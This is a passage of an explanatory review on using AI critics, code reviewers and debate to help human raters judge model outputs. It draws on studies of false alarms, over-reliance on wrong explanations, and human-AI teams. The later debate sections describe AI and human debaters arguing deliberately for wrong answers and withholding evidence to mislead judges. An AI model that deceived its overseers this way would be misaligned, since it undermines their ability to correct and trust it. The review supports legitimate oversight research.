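OpenAI applied this reasoning to the reviewer in Codex, its programming agent. The reviewer examines pull requests, which are sets of changes to a project proposed by a programmer or an agent. It uses the same underlying model as the agent that writes the code, but has a different task. Trębacz and colleagues chose to let the reviewer miss more real errors in exchange for fewer false alarms, because they expected programmers to switch off a tool that raised too many. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI.

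Earlier code review tools usually saw only the changed lines and a little of the surrounding code. With only that context, GPT-5 made many valuable comments but also raised many false alarms. When OpenAI let it read the whole project and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved it further.

Seeing the whole project or running code would help a reviewer tell real errors from false ones. A reviewer that sees only a new function may warn that an empty list will crash the program. If it can read the rest of the project, it may find that all the code that calls the function checks for empty lists first, and drop the warning. If it can run code, it can test the function with an empty list.

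OpenAI's results don't separate the effect of reading the project from that of running code. Reading may matter more in practice, because AI reviewers seldom run code. Yang and colleagues found that their reviewers spent about 75% of their steps reading and searching, and 8% running code. Running code did sometimes help, as when Claude Opus 5 tested a video-downloading program on nine archived web pages and showed that it found the right identifiers on only two.

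Access alone doesn't ensure a correct diagnosis, though. In the same study, reviewers opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Extra context can mislead them. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a note in the code and the description of the change both said it worked as intended.

#### How often programmers acted on its comments

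Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex. Programmers changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for comments on pull requests written by people. These are OpenAI's figures about its own product. They also don't show what share of Codex's pull requests were corrected, since one pull request can receive several comments.

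Like the overall rate of 52.7%, these figures measure what programmers acted on, not what was correct. The programmers often used Codex to make the change, so going along with a doubtful comment may have been easier than working out whether it was wrong. Programmers also ignore comments for reasons other than a mistake by the reviewer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 383 code suggestions from AI reviewers that programmers on public projects had not adopted. Of these, 28.7% were incorrect. In another 24.0% of cases, the programmer applied a different fix, which suggests that the reviewer had found something worth fixing. Other suggestions were unnecessary, or the programmer preferred another style.

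The gap between 46% and 53% is therefore hard to interpret. The reviewer may be less accurate on Codex's code, perhaps because it misses the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the code. But people may also treat comments on an agent's work differently from comments on their own. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective in both cases, and acknowledge that the two sets of pull requests differ in other ways.

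Over 80% of programmers' reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive. These reactions probably leave out many people who ignored the comments. *HalluJudge* (2026) reports that Atlassian, a software company, collected 2,000 comments from its own AI reviewer and obtained developer feedback on 557. Developers gave a thumbs-up to 370 of these, about two thirds.

#### What more thinking time buys

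OpenAI also tested how recall depends on the inference budget, the amount of computing the reviewer may use on one review. The researchers ran the newer reviewer with different budgets on code containing problems that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. The newer reviewer found a large share of the serious problems even with a small fraction of the tokens that Codex had used to write the code. Recall was consistently higher on code written by people than on Codex's code, where it also fell faster as the budget shrank.

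This supports the idea that checking code can take less effort than writing it, at least for the kinds of problems an AI reviewer had already found, since the test couldn't include any that the earlier reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues say that extra budget mostly improved the reviewer's confidence estimates and reduced false alarms. But as they acknowledge, the test can't show whether a new finding is correct unless someone checks it, so the evidence on false alarms is weaker than the evidence on recall.

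Yang and colleagues found that effort had a larger effect on recall with a different model and set of bugs. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, caught about 36% of bugs at its lowest effort setting and 57% at its highest, which cost 23 times as much. Asking stronger models for a comprehensive review raised recall much more cheaply.

### Why training and human review need different settings

Developers also use automated checks while training a model to write code, and Trębacz and colleagues argue that these should be much more sensitive. Nobody has to read the warnings, so checking them takes almost no time. The checks can also use extra information about the task, so they don't have to guess what the programmer wanted. If checking takes no time and a false alarm does as much harm as losing one minute, the threshold in the earlier example falls from 21% to below 2%.

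A reviewer for people works with unclear requirements and unfamiliar conventions, and its readers can stop paying attention, so precision matters more than it does for a checker used in training. OpenAI therefore trains the reviewer separately. A model that learns to satisfy an oversensitive checker may start writing overcautious or oddly stylised code, which would be harder for people to review.

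Training checks should not be too sensitive, because a false complaint that a checker makes consistently can teach the model the wrong rule, just as an error that raters share can. GPT-4o's 451 rejections of correct programs would be a poor training signal if many of them involved the same invented requirements, because the model might learn to add pointless safeguards to every function.

A critic that helps raters has to serve both the person who reads its comments and the training that uses that person's ratings. Copying the sensitive settings of an automated checker would probably be a mistake, because raters would have to spend time sorting out the extra false claims themselves.

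### Independent counts of false alarms

To count false alarms properly, researchers need some code with nothing wrong in it. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 pull requests from popular Python projects. Half contained a problem that a human reviewer had raised and the programmer had fixed. The other half had no known problems beyond trivial ones, so any comment on them counted as a false alarm.

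*OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared newer models on another set of pull requests. It also introduces its own review tool, so its figures for competing tools deserve some caution.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR-Review with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 23% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Hybrid-Review with DeepSeek-R1 | 3% | 28% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Codex | 28% | 5% | *OpenCodeReview* |
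| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 13% | *OpenCodeReview* |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max | 7–8% | 23–29% | *OpenCodeReview* |
| OpenCodeReview | 25–38% | 12–20% | *OpenCodeReview* |

The two studies used different code and scoring, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but both show a trade-off between finding more problems and making fewer false claims. Hybrid-Review found slightly more problems than PR-Review but made 7.6 false claims per pull request, compared with PR-Review's 1.1. Codex's few comments were relatively accurate, which fits OpenAI's stated priorities. Its recall was 5%, so a Codex review without comments is very weak evidence that the code is sound. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

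These precision figures are probably too low. Zeng and colleagues counted a comment as correct only if it matched something a human reviewer had raised, so a real bug that the human reviewers had missed would count as a false alarm. They also left out purely cosmetic problems, so accurate comments about those would count as false alarms too. A precision of 17% would be just below the 21% threshold in the earlier example, but the figure is too uncertain to show that programmers would be better off without the tool.

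More generous scoring gives very different results. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether each comment was useful, counting valid suggestions about style as well as bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist had 78.0% of its comments judged useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. The best reviewers found about a third. Three experts who labelled the same 60 comments often disagreed, with agreement between pairs ranging from 0.48 to 0.75.

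Precision also depends on the share of sound code in a test, as in the earlier example of an improving policy. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) measured how well models and people spotted faulty items in a set of programming tasks. GPT-5 caught 37% of the faulty items and wrongly flagged 15% of the sound ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 caught 92% and wrongly flagged 62%. Their precision was still almost the same, at 95% and 93%, because about nine in ten items were faulty (calculated from the published rates). With equal numbers of faulty and sound items, precision would have been about 71% for GPT-5 and 60% for Claude. The two human checkers caught 96% and 99% of faulty items but also wrongly flagged 31% of sound ones.

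Some methods improve the trade-off between catching real errors and adding false ones. Pereira and colleagues tested four models, and having each one criticise and revise its own review improved both bug detection and the share of useful comments. *OpenCodeReview* credits its better balance to a separate checking step. Zeng and colleagues improved their results by having a model combine several reviews and drop the errors. Like Force Sampling Beam Search, these methods use extra computing to filter a larger set of comments. Human reviewers who delete false claims do similar work but cost more.

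The newest models are clearly better at finding bugs. Yang and colleagues report that the share of bugs caught within five comments rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5 in July. They didn't measure false alarms, so it is less clear whether precision also improved.

### Do reviewers get tired of the comments?

The evidence on reviewer fatigue is mostly indirect, but AI reviewers do produce a lot to read. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted 39,122 review comments on AI-written pull requests to popular projects and found that AI agents wrote 71.6% of the comments.

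Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 public projects. Conversations started by an AI reviewer ended after the first comment 85–87% of the time. Programmers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of those from people. Tired programmers may have skipped automated comments, but some of the suggestions were also wrong, and a programmer can fix a problem without replying. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' opening comments on human-written code led directly to a related change.

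A better test would follow the same reviewers over time, vary the number of false alarms they see, and measure whether they begin to dismiss correct comments. Yang and colleagues summarise the closest evidence, a controlled study with expert developers. Developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. The comments also drew their attention to different parts of the code, which could be harmful if a critic points to the wrong place.

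## What raters do when the critique is wrong

A wrong critique wastes a rater's time and can also change the rating. CriticGPT's review of the "/safedir" function was mostly sound, but a worse critique might report a fault that the function doesn't have, and a rater who believed it would mark the answer down. Another might make two true complaints about error handling but miss the flawed prefix check, and a rater who took it for a full review might stop looking for faults. A third might compare the function with a clumsier one that checks directories properly, and still recommend the tidier original.

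Raters can check a flaw that the critique invented, because the comment names a line to look at, but they have no comment to check when the critique misses a flaw. An argument for the wrong verdict poses a different problem, because its conclusion can be false even if every reason it gives is true (the tidy function may well handle errors better).

Experiments rarely distinguish critiques that invent a flaw from critiques that miss one. Most show people an AI's verdict with its reasons and record whether the verdict was right. In fact-checking, an assistant invents a flaw when it calls a true sentence false and misses one when it calls a false sentence true, but the main studies report the two errors together.

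### When an unreliable critic still pays

Let p be the share of answers on which the critic is right. Raters' accuracy with its help is then

assisted accuracy = p × (accuracy when the critic is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the critic is wrong)

Unassisted accuracy on the same answers splits in the same way. If raters gain G percentage points when the critic is right and lose L points when it is wrong, the help changes their overall accuracy by

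p × G − (1 − p) × L

which is positive when

p > L / (G + L)

When a correct critique raises raters' accuracy by 15 points and a wrong one lowers it by 20, the critic has to be right more than 57% of the time (20/35) to improve accuracy on average. A critic that is right half the time would lower accuracy by 2.5 points, and one that is right 80% of the time would raise it by 8.

That average gain of 8 points includes one answer in five on which raters do 20 points worse than they would have done alone. These errors may also matter more than ordinary ones, because they follow the critic's mistakes and a reward model can learn the pattern. If losing one correct verdict counts as much as gaining three, the threshold rises from 57% to 60/75, or 80%.

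G and L depend on the rater as well as the critic. A rater who copies every verdict is right exactly when the critic is, so copying improves the rater's accuracy only if the critic is more accurate than the rater working alone. If a rater ignores the critic, G and L are both zero. The loss may grow as a critic improves, if raters see fewer mistakes and stop checking.

Both numbers have to come from comparing assisted and unassisted raters on the same answers, because answers that a critic misjudges tend to be hard for people too. Comparing assisted raters' accuracy when the critic is right with their accuracy when it is wrong would exaggerate the harm from wrong critiques.

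### Fact-checking with explanations that may be wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues collected the figures needed for this calculation in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). They recruited 80 crowdworkers through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and asked each to judge 20 claims as true or false, with no time limit. The claims came from a game in which people write statements based on Wikipedia to fool other players. Half were true, and checking any of them required at least two sentences from Wikipedia.

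The researchers divided the crowdworkers into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs that a search program had found in Wikipedia. A third saw a verdict and short explanation that GPT-3.5, a ChatGPT model of the time, had generated from those paragraphs. The fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The fifth saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

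GPT-3.5's verdict was right on 78% of the claims. This is how often people were right in each group, depending on whether that verdict was right:

| What people saw | GPT-3.5's verdict right | GPT-3.5's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

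Compared with seeing only the claim, seeing GPT-3.5's explanation raised people's accuracy by 26 percentage points when the explanation was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong. Explanations with these effects improve overall accuracy if more than 35% (14/40) of them are right. GPT-3.5 was right far more often than that, and overall accuracy rose from 59% to 74%. But on the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong, people did worse than chance.

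The explanation looks less useful when compared with the paragraphs, which brought overall accuracy to 73%. People who read the explanation did 8 points better than those who read the paragraphs when the explanation was right, and 19 points worse when it was wrong. GPT-3.5 therefore had to be right more than 70% of the time for its explanations to beat the paragraphs on accuracy, and it was right only slightly more often than that. The explanation's clear advantage was speed, since people took about one minute per claim with it and two and a half with the paragraphs.

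Explanations also changed which claims people got wrong. At the rates in the table, GPT-3.5 would misjudge 220 of 1,000 claims. People working alone would make about 416 errors, 27% of them on those 220 claims. With explanations, they would make about 244 errors, 59% of them on those claims. A developer would get fewer wrong ratings, but most of the remaining ones would repeat the assistant's mistakes.

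#### Why people believed the explanations

People spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, which suggests that they weren't telling the two apart. Many wrote that an explanation looked convincing because it quoted Wikipedia, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others said they knew nothing about the topic and trusted the explanation.

Raters who caught a wrong explanation most often did so by noticing that it contradicted itself. One true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called it false, then stated that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Readers can spot that contradiction without outside knowledge, but they can't catch a wrong explanation this way if it is consistent with itself.

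People also rejected correct explanations, usually because of something they thought they knew. One participant accepted a false claim about a music room at Alcatraz because they seemed to remember it from a tour.

Showing the paragraphs next to the explanation helped less than one would hope. On the claims GPT-3.5 misjudged, people were 43% accurate with both and 54% accurate with the paragraphs alone. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they did read the extra material. The groups were small, and neither the 11-point drop nor the 8-point gain on the other claims is firm evidence that the combination differs from paragraphs alone.

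Part of the problem is that the explanation can be wrong when the paragraphs also lack the evidence a rater would need to check it. GPT-3.5 was right 80.4% of the time when the search found all the necessary evidence, and 67.6% of the time when it didn't.

### People and AI against the better of the two

GPT-3.5 on its own, at 78%, was more accurate than the people who read its explanations, at 74%. Adding a person to a critic improves on the critic only if

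(1 − p) × (accuracy when the critic is wrong) > p × (error rate when the critic is right)

The left side is the share of the critic's mistakes that people correct, and the right side is the share of its correct verdicts that they wrongly reject. By Si and colleagues' figures, people corrected the critic's mistakes on about 8% of all claims and wrongly rejected its correct verdicts on about 10%.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores within a group, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever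 did better alone, the people or the AI, with a g of −0.23 and a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were more accurate than the AI, combining them beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was more accurate, adding people made the result worse than leaving it alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks:

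| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can see that the AI has confused two species, but a person who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has no basis for overruling it. If so, critics are least safe for raters working outside their expertise, who also need the most help.

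Rating an answer is closer to the tasks on which combinations of people and AI did badly. The combinations did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), but not when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19, though this could be chance). Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

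These averages cover doctors, students and crowdworkers on very different tasks, and few of the experiments resemble rating a chatbot's answers. Comparing the combination with the better partner is also a demanding test, since a developer may need a person in the process for other reasons. Publication bias is a smaller worry, because journals would be more likely to favour studies where the combination succeeded.

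Newer models have not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two partners (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the effects came with a measurement of the AI alone, so the second figure is based on much less data. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

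Crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, and combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Both findings matter for rating, but they are correlations across studies that differed in many other ways. In the earlier review, only three experiments had assigned people and AI separate parts in advance, too few to show a benefit.

### Paid raters with a more accurate assistant

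The assistant that Jain and colleagues tested in 2025 was right on 87.7% of sentences, well above GPT-3.5's 78% on its harder claims. The researchers gave people 611 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 75% or lower, without planting any errors. They then measured accuracy on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, of which it got only 60.5% right. The people were paid raters from Prolific, screened for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. Ten separate groups, averaging about 72 people each, saw different parts of the assistant's output or none of it.

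Jain and colleagues measured under-reliance as how often raters were wrong when the assistant was right. They counted over-reliance only when raters did worse on sentences the assistant got wrong than unassisted raters did on the same sentences. The over-reliance test is stricter and better because it doesn't attribute to the assistant errors that raters would have made anyway.

Raters who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdicts were correct 86% of the time when the assistant was right, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. When the assistant was wrong, they did significantly worse than unassisted raters, who were correct 61.5% of the time. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Because the assistant was right 60.5% of the time, a loss of 22 or 23 points when it was wrong would be enough to cancel the gain of almost 15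 points when it was right. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations gained accuracy when the assistant was right and lost none when it was wrong.

Raters became more accurate with experience, but the assistant could still mislead them. In a later round with people from the same pool, unassisted accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing these raters the assistant's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, lowered their odds of reaching a correct verdict by about 27%. In terms of the formula, better raters gain less when the assistant is right and lose more when it is wrong, so the same assistant can go from having no net effect to being harmful as raters improve.

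### When every rater reads the same critique

A majority vote removes only the mistakes that raters don't share, and a shared critique gives them a reason to make the same one.

When several raters read the same explanation, their majority vote can end up reflecting little except that explanation. Suppose five raters read it and then judge the claim separately, each with the accuracy that Si and colleagues measured. When the explanation is right, the majority will be right 98% of the time. When it is wrong, the majority will be right only 24% of the time, compared with 35% for a single rater. Overall accuracy still rises from 76% for a single rater to about 82% for the five. With many more raters, however, the majority would side with the explanation nearly every time, and accuracy would fall back to the explanation's own 78%. The calculation assumes, unrealistically, that all claims with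 right explanations are equally hard, and that all claims with wrong explanations are too.

Agreement among assisted raters is weak evidence that they are right. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from academic publishing. ChatGPT-5.1 wrote a critique, without a score, of a paper that a machine-learning conference had rejected. Four people (three AI researchers and a doctoral student) read the critique and gave the paper scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6, where 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 just above. The conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

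Wang and colleagues suggest that the detailed critique, which listed many strengths and weaknesses, may have anchored everyone's scores near the middle. That is plausible, and two of the four people never opened the paper. But this is only one paper and four people, and different people might have agreed more even without the critique. The original reviewers had also seen the authors' reply to criticism. Nobody knows what score the paper deserved, so we can't tell whether the critique made the scores better or worse.

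It does show that a critique can influence a rater's verdict without stating one. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.1 to score the paper from the same critique, it gave an 8. The critique evidently left a lot of room for interpretation, but the four people interpreted it in nearly the same way.

Giving each rater a different critique could preserve some independence, but critiques from one model may contain the same error. A developer would do better to leave some raters without a critique and compare their verdicts with those of the others.

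### Crowdworkers and ordinary users

*On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* describes another experiment, in which crowdworkers judged the truth of statements with and without a language model's labels and explanations. Wrong labels misled these workers too, and those who saw the model's output tended to overestimate how truthful statements were. In a rating task, this would mean accepting flawed answers more often than rejecting sound ones.

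Evidence from ordinary users supports the same conclusion but applies less directly, because nobody asks them to check an answer carefully or pays them to rate it. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised experiment in which people saw a language model's fact-checks of political headlines. *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the model was good at flagging false headlines, but its fact-checks didn't consistently help people tell true headlines from false ones. In some cases they lowered trust in true headlines or raised belief in dubious ones. Political headlines are an unusually hard test, since people often already have opinions about them.

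*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes an experiment meant to represent everyday users, in which half of the AI's answers to science and maths problems were deliberately wrong. One-sided explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers.

### Changing when and how raters see the advice

#### Judging before seeing the critique

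A developer can ask raters to record a verdict before they see the critique, then let them revise that verdict afterward. This makes raters first judge the answer without the critique's influence. If the developer keeps both verdicts and includes some answers with known bugs, it can also count how many correct verdicts raters abandoned after seeing the critique, a harm that doesn't show up in an average.

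The evidence for this is encouraging but indirect. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, done before ChatGPT existed, as showing that making an initial decision can reduce over-reliance. But people who become warier of all advice will also reject more of the good advice. Palod and colleagues describe a later study by Bo and colleagues in which several interventions made people rely less on wrong advice from language models without improving appropriate reliance.

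Showing raters explanations for both sides can easily lower accuracy overall. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who saw both sides did 21 points better when GPT-3.5 was wrong, and 14 points worse when it was right, than people who saw only its single explanation. Because GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time, accuracy would fall by about 6 points on average. A developer might still accept that loss to avoid teaching a policy the critic's errors.

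Medical research gives another reason not to assume that separating the two judgements is best. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies, in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed over to the other. A hand-off differs from recording a verdict first, so the finding is at most a reason to test the procedure on raters before adopting it.

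#### Warnings and confidence scores

Warnings are easy to add, but they don't seem to be enough. Jain and colleagues told raters in several places that the assistant's summary and evidence could mislead them and that its predicted rating could be wrong. Raters still over-relied on the full output. Every assisted group saw warnings, so the experiment can't show whether raters would have done worse without them.

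A general warning gives a rater little to act on, because it applies equally to the comments that are right. A confidence score is more specific, and the assistant's scores were fairly accurate, but raters who saw a verdict with its score still did significantly worse when the assistant was wrong. With the verdict alone, the drop fell just short of significance. There is therefore no good evidence that adding the score made raters do worse, but it clearly didn't prevent the drop.

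Raters' own confidence might be more useful. In the crowdsourcing study of misinformation, people reported lower confidence when they made mistakes by relying on the model, so a developer could send raters' least confident verdicts to someone else. This would not catch every mistake, since Si and colleagues' participants rated their confidence above 0.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when they were wrong.

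#### Showing help selectively

Si and colleagues proposed showing people the explanation when it is likely to be right and only the source paragraphs when it is likely to be wrong. In the formula, this raises p when people see an explanation and avoids much of the loss when they don't. This method requires an assistant that can predict its own mistakes.

Jain and colleagues tried mixing different kinds of help in this way with such an assistant. It was no better than giving people the same kind of help for every sentence they rated. They suspect this is because the assistant was so accurate when it was confident that people could add nothing on those sentences, whatever help they saw. Mixing might work better for tasks where the assistant is often wrong even when it is confident.

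#### Training raters on the critic's mistakes

Raters can only learn when to distrust a critic if they find out when it was wrong, and in most experiments they never do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review. The typical study lasted one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice. Only ten gave participants the correct answer after each task.

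Berger and colleagues found that explanations without this feedback were associated with worse results than the better partner achieved alone (g = −0.31). Explanations with feedback were associated with better results (g = 0.30), but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, which includes zero. The original review averaged the two situations, which may explain why explanations seemed to make no difference there. But no study had assigned feedback at random, and those that offered it may have differed in other ways.

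Feedback is still more promising than a warning, because it could teach a rater which kinds of comment to doubt. A programmer who has seen a critic wrongly flag library names several times can learn to check those names and to trust its comments on logic. In three studies with detailed enough data, Berger and colleagues found that people learned over time to side with a more accurate AI, provided the task gave them useful signals about when it was right.

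Raters normally have no correct answers to check their judgments against, but a developer could provide them by inserting bugs into programs. The developer could train raters on a mix of these programs and sound ones, show a critique of each, and afterwards reveal which comments were true. Sound programs would be essential, since raters who practised only on faulty code would learn to accept every complaint. The training would need repeating whenever the developer replaced the critic, because a new model may make different mistakes.

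## Showing raters arguments on both sides

A rater who reads a single critique is unlikely to notice what it leaves out. Debate adds a second model that argues for the opposite verdict. The rater, whom researchers call the judge, reads both sides and decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

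In a debate about the "/safedir" function, one model might argue that the code is sound because it converts the path to its full form and handles errors. Both points are true, and a rater who read only this argument might accept the code. The opponent would quote the line with the prefix check and point out that "/safedir_old" passes it. An opponent can also expose an invented flaw. If a critic claims that the function lets users overwrite files, the other side can quote the line that opens the file in read mode.

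Debate relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie. The opponent has to spot the error, and the judge has to follow the refutation. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2020 project by Barnes and Christiano, mostly on physics puzzles, where this assumption failed. A dishonest debater could make an argument with many steps, and even when both debaters knew it was wrong, neither could confidently say which step contained the mistake.

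Michael and colleagues measured what an opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The experimenter assigns the answer at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong one about half the time. The researchers meant consultancy to represent a worst case of ordinary rating, in which a model actively tries to get false answers accepted. A normal critic should be right more than half the time, so debate may beat consultancy without beating an ordinary critique.

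### Two early studies that found no benefit

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used arguments by 14 freelance writers. The writers read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words and argued for a right or wrong answer to a question about the plot. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations from the story.

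The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose between two answers. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, the story with quotations chosen for both answers, or the story with those quotations and the arguments. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and quotations. Adding the arguments didn't help, and a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

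The writers had worked independently, so neither side answered the other. The researchers fixed this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), where new writers rebutted the original arguments. This time the judges were the best 16 of 32 freelancers, with up to five minutes per judgement. When they saw the story and quotations, they chose the right answer 74.8% of the time and the wrong one 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. When they also saw the arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant.

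Weak arguments don't seem to explain this. Parrish and colleagues graded a sample of the arguments from 1 to 10. The average was above 7, and arguments for right answers scored higher than those for wrong ones.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Michael and colleagues used questions from the same collection of stories but didn't let the judge see the story at all. The debaters could read all of it and reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop. Most of the human debaters were on New York University's debate team. Other debates used GPT-4 as the debater.

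*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with GPT-4 Turbo on both sides. For each turn, a program sampled 16 versions of the argument and a model picked the most persuasive. Twenty-one paid judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

| Who argued | Judges' accuracy with debate | With consultancy | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
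| People | 84% | 74% | Michael and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | Michael and colleagues |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% | Khan and colleagues |

The ten-point gain with human debaters is fairly weak evidence on its own. It only just reached significance (p = 0.04), and the researchers added consultancy several months after they began collecting debates, by which time the group of participants had changed. Khan and colleagues' result is stronger. They assigned the sides at random, and debate beat consultancy both when judges only read a transcript and when they could ask questions.

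Debate probably didn't help with GPT-4 in 2023 because GPT-4 argued badly. It quoted much less new material than people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates had already appeared. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. When it argued alone, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time if it defended the right one. People who argued alone for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

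#### Where judges went wrong

The errors in both studies support the main argument for having an opponent. Khan and colleagues read every transcript that had led a judge to the wrong answer. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. The consultant quoted passages that seemed to fit and avoided those that would have settled the question. The judge's questions often didn't bring out the missing passages, and the judge couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding evidence or none existed.

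Most failed debates (67%) failed because the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. Michael and colleagues found the same pattern with human debaters, though from only about 25 wrong judgements in each format. In a quarter of the failed debates, judges also made the mistake of stopping after one round, before either side could answer the other.

Better arguers should therefore make debate more reliable and consultancy less so. Khan and colleagues found this when AI models did the judging. They also found that weaker debaters made human judges less accurate.

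Judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. In debates that judges only read, discarding every judgement made with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those.

### Why the results differ

The most important difference among the four experiments was probably what judges could see for themselves. Parrish and colleagues' judges could search the story, so the arguments had to add something to what they found there, while Michael and colleagues' judges relied entirely on the debaters. People in Khan and colleagues' study were right only 60% of the time without any transcript, although that figure comes from a separate round with 24 questions.

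Rebuttals alone can't explain the difference, since Parrish and colleagues' second experiment included them. The judge's questions can't explain it either, because Khan and colleagues found the same accuracy whether or not judges could ask questions. Michael and colleagues suggest that open-ended debates discourage false claims because the other side can always reply, but debate also worked in Khan and colleagues' study, where it always ended after three rounds.

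The studies also tested different things. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments helped people who already had quotations from both sides, and found that they didn't. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues tested whether two opposing advocates were better than one. The second advocate added evidence as well as arguments, and neither study gave human judges the quotations alone, so it is unclear how much the arguments themselves contributed.

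Khan and colleagues found that an AI judge was most accurate when shown only the quotations, less accurate when shown both quotations and arguments, and least accurate when shown only the arguments. This suggests that the arguments contributed little. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports a related comparison, also with AI judges.

In that 2024 paper, judges were right on 56.7% of hard questions with a single advocate, 62.0% when two advocates argued separately, and 65.7% when the advocates could answer each other. Most of the improvement came from hearing both sides.

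Opposing advocates may therefore be useful mainly because each has a reason to find evidence the other would leave out. This also explains why genuine quotations matter. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a version of the story in which it was right, and the judge would have no way of knowing.

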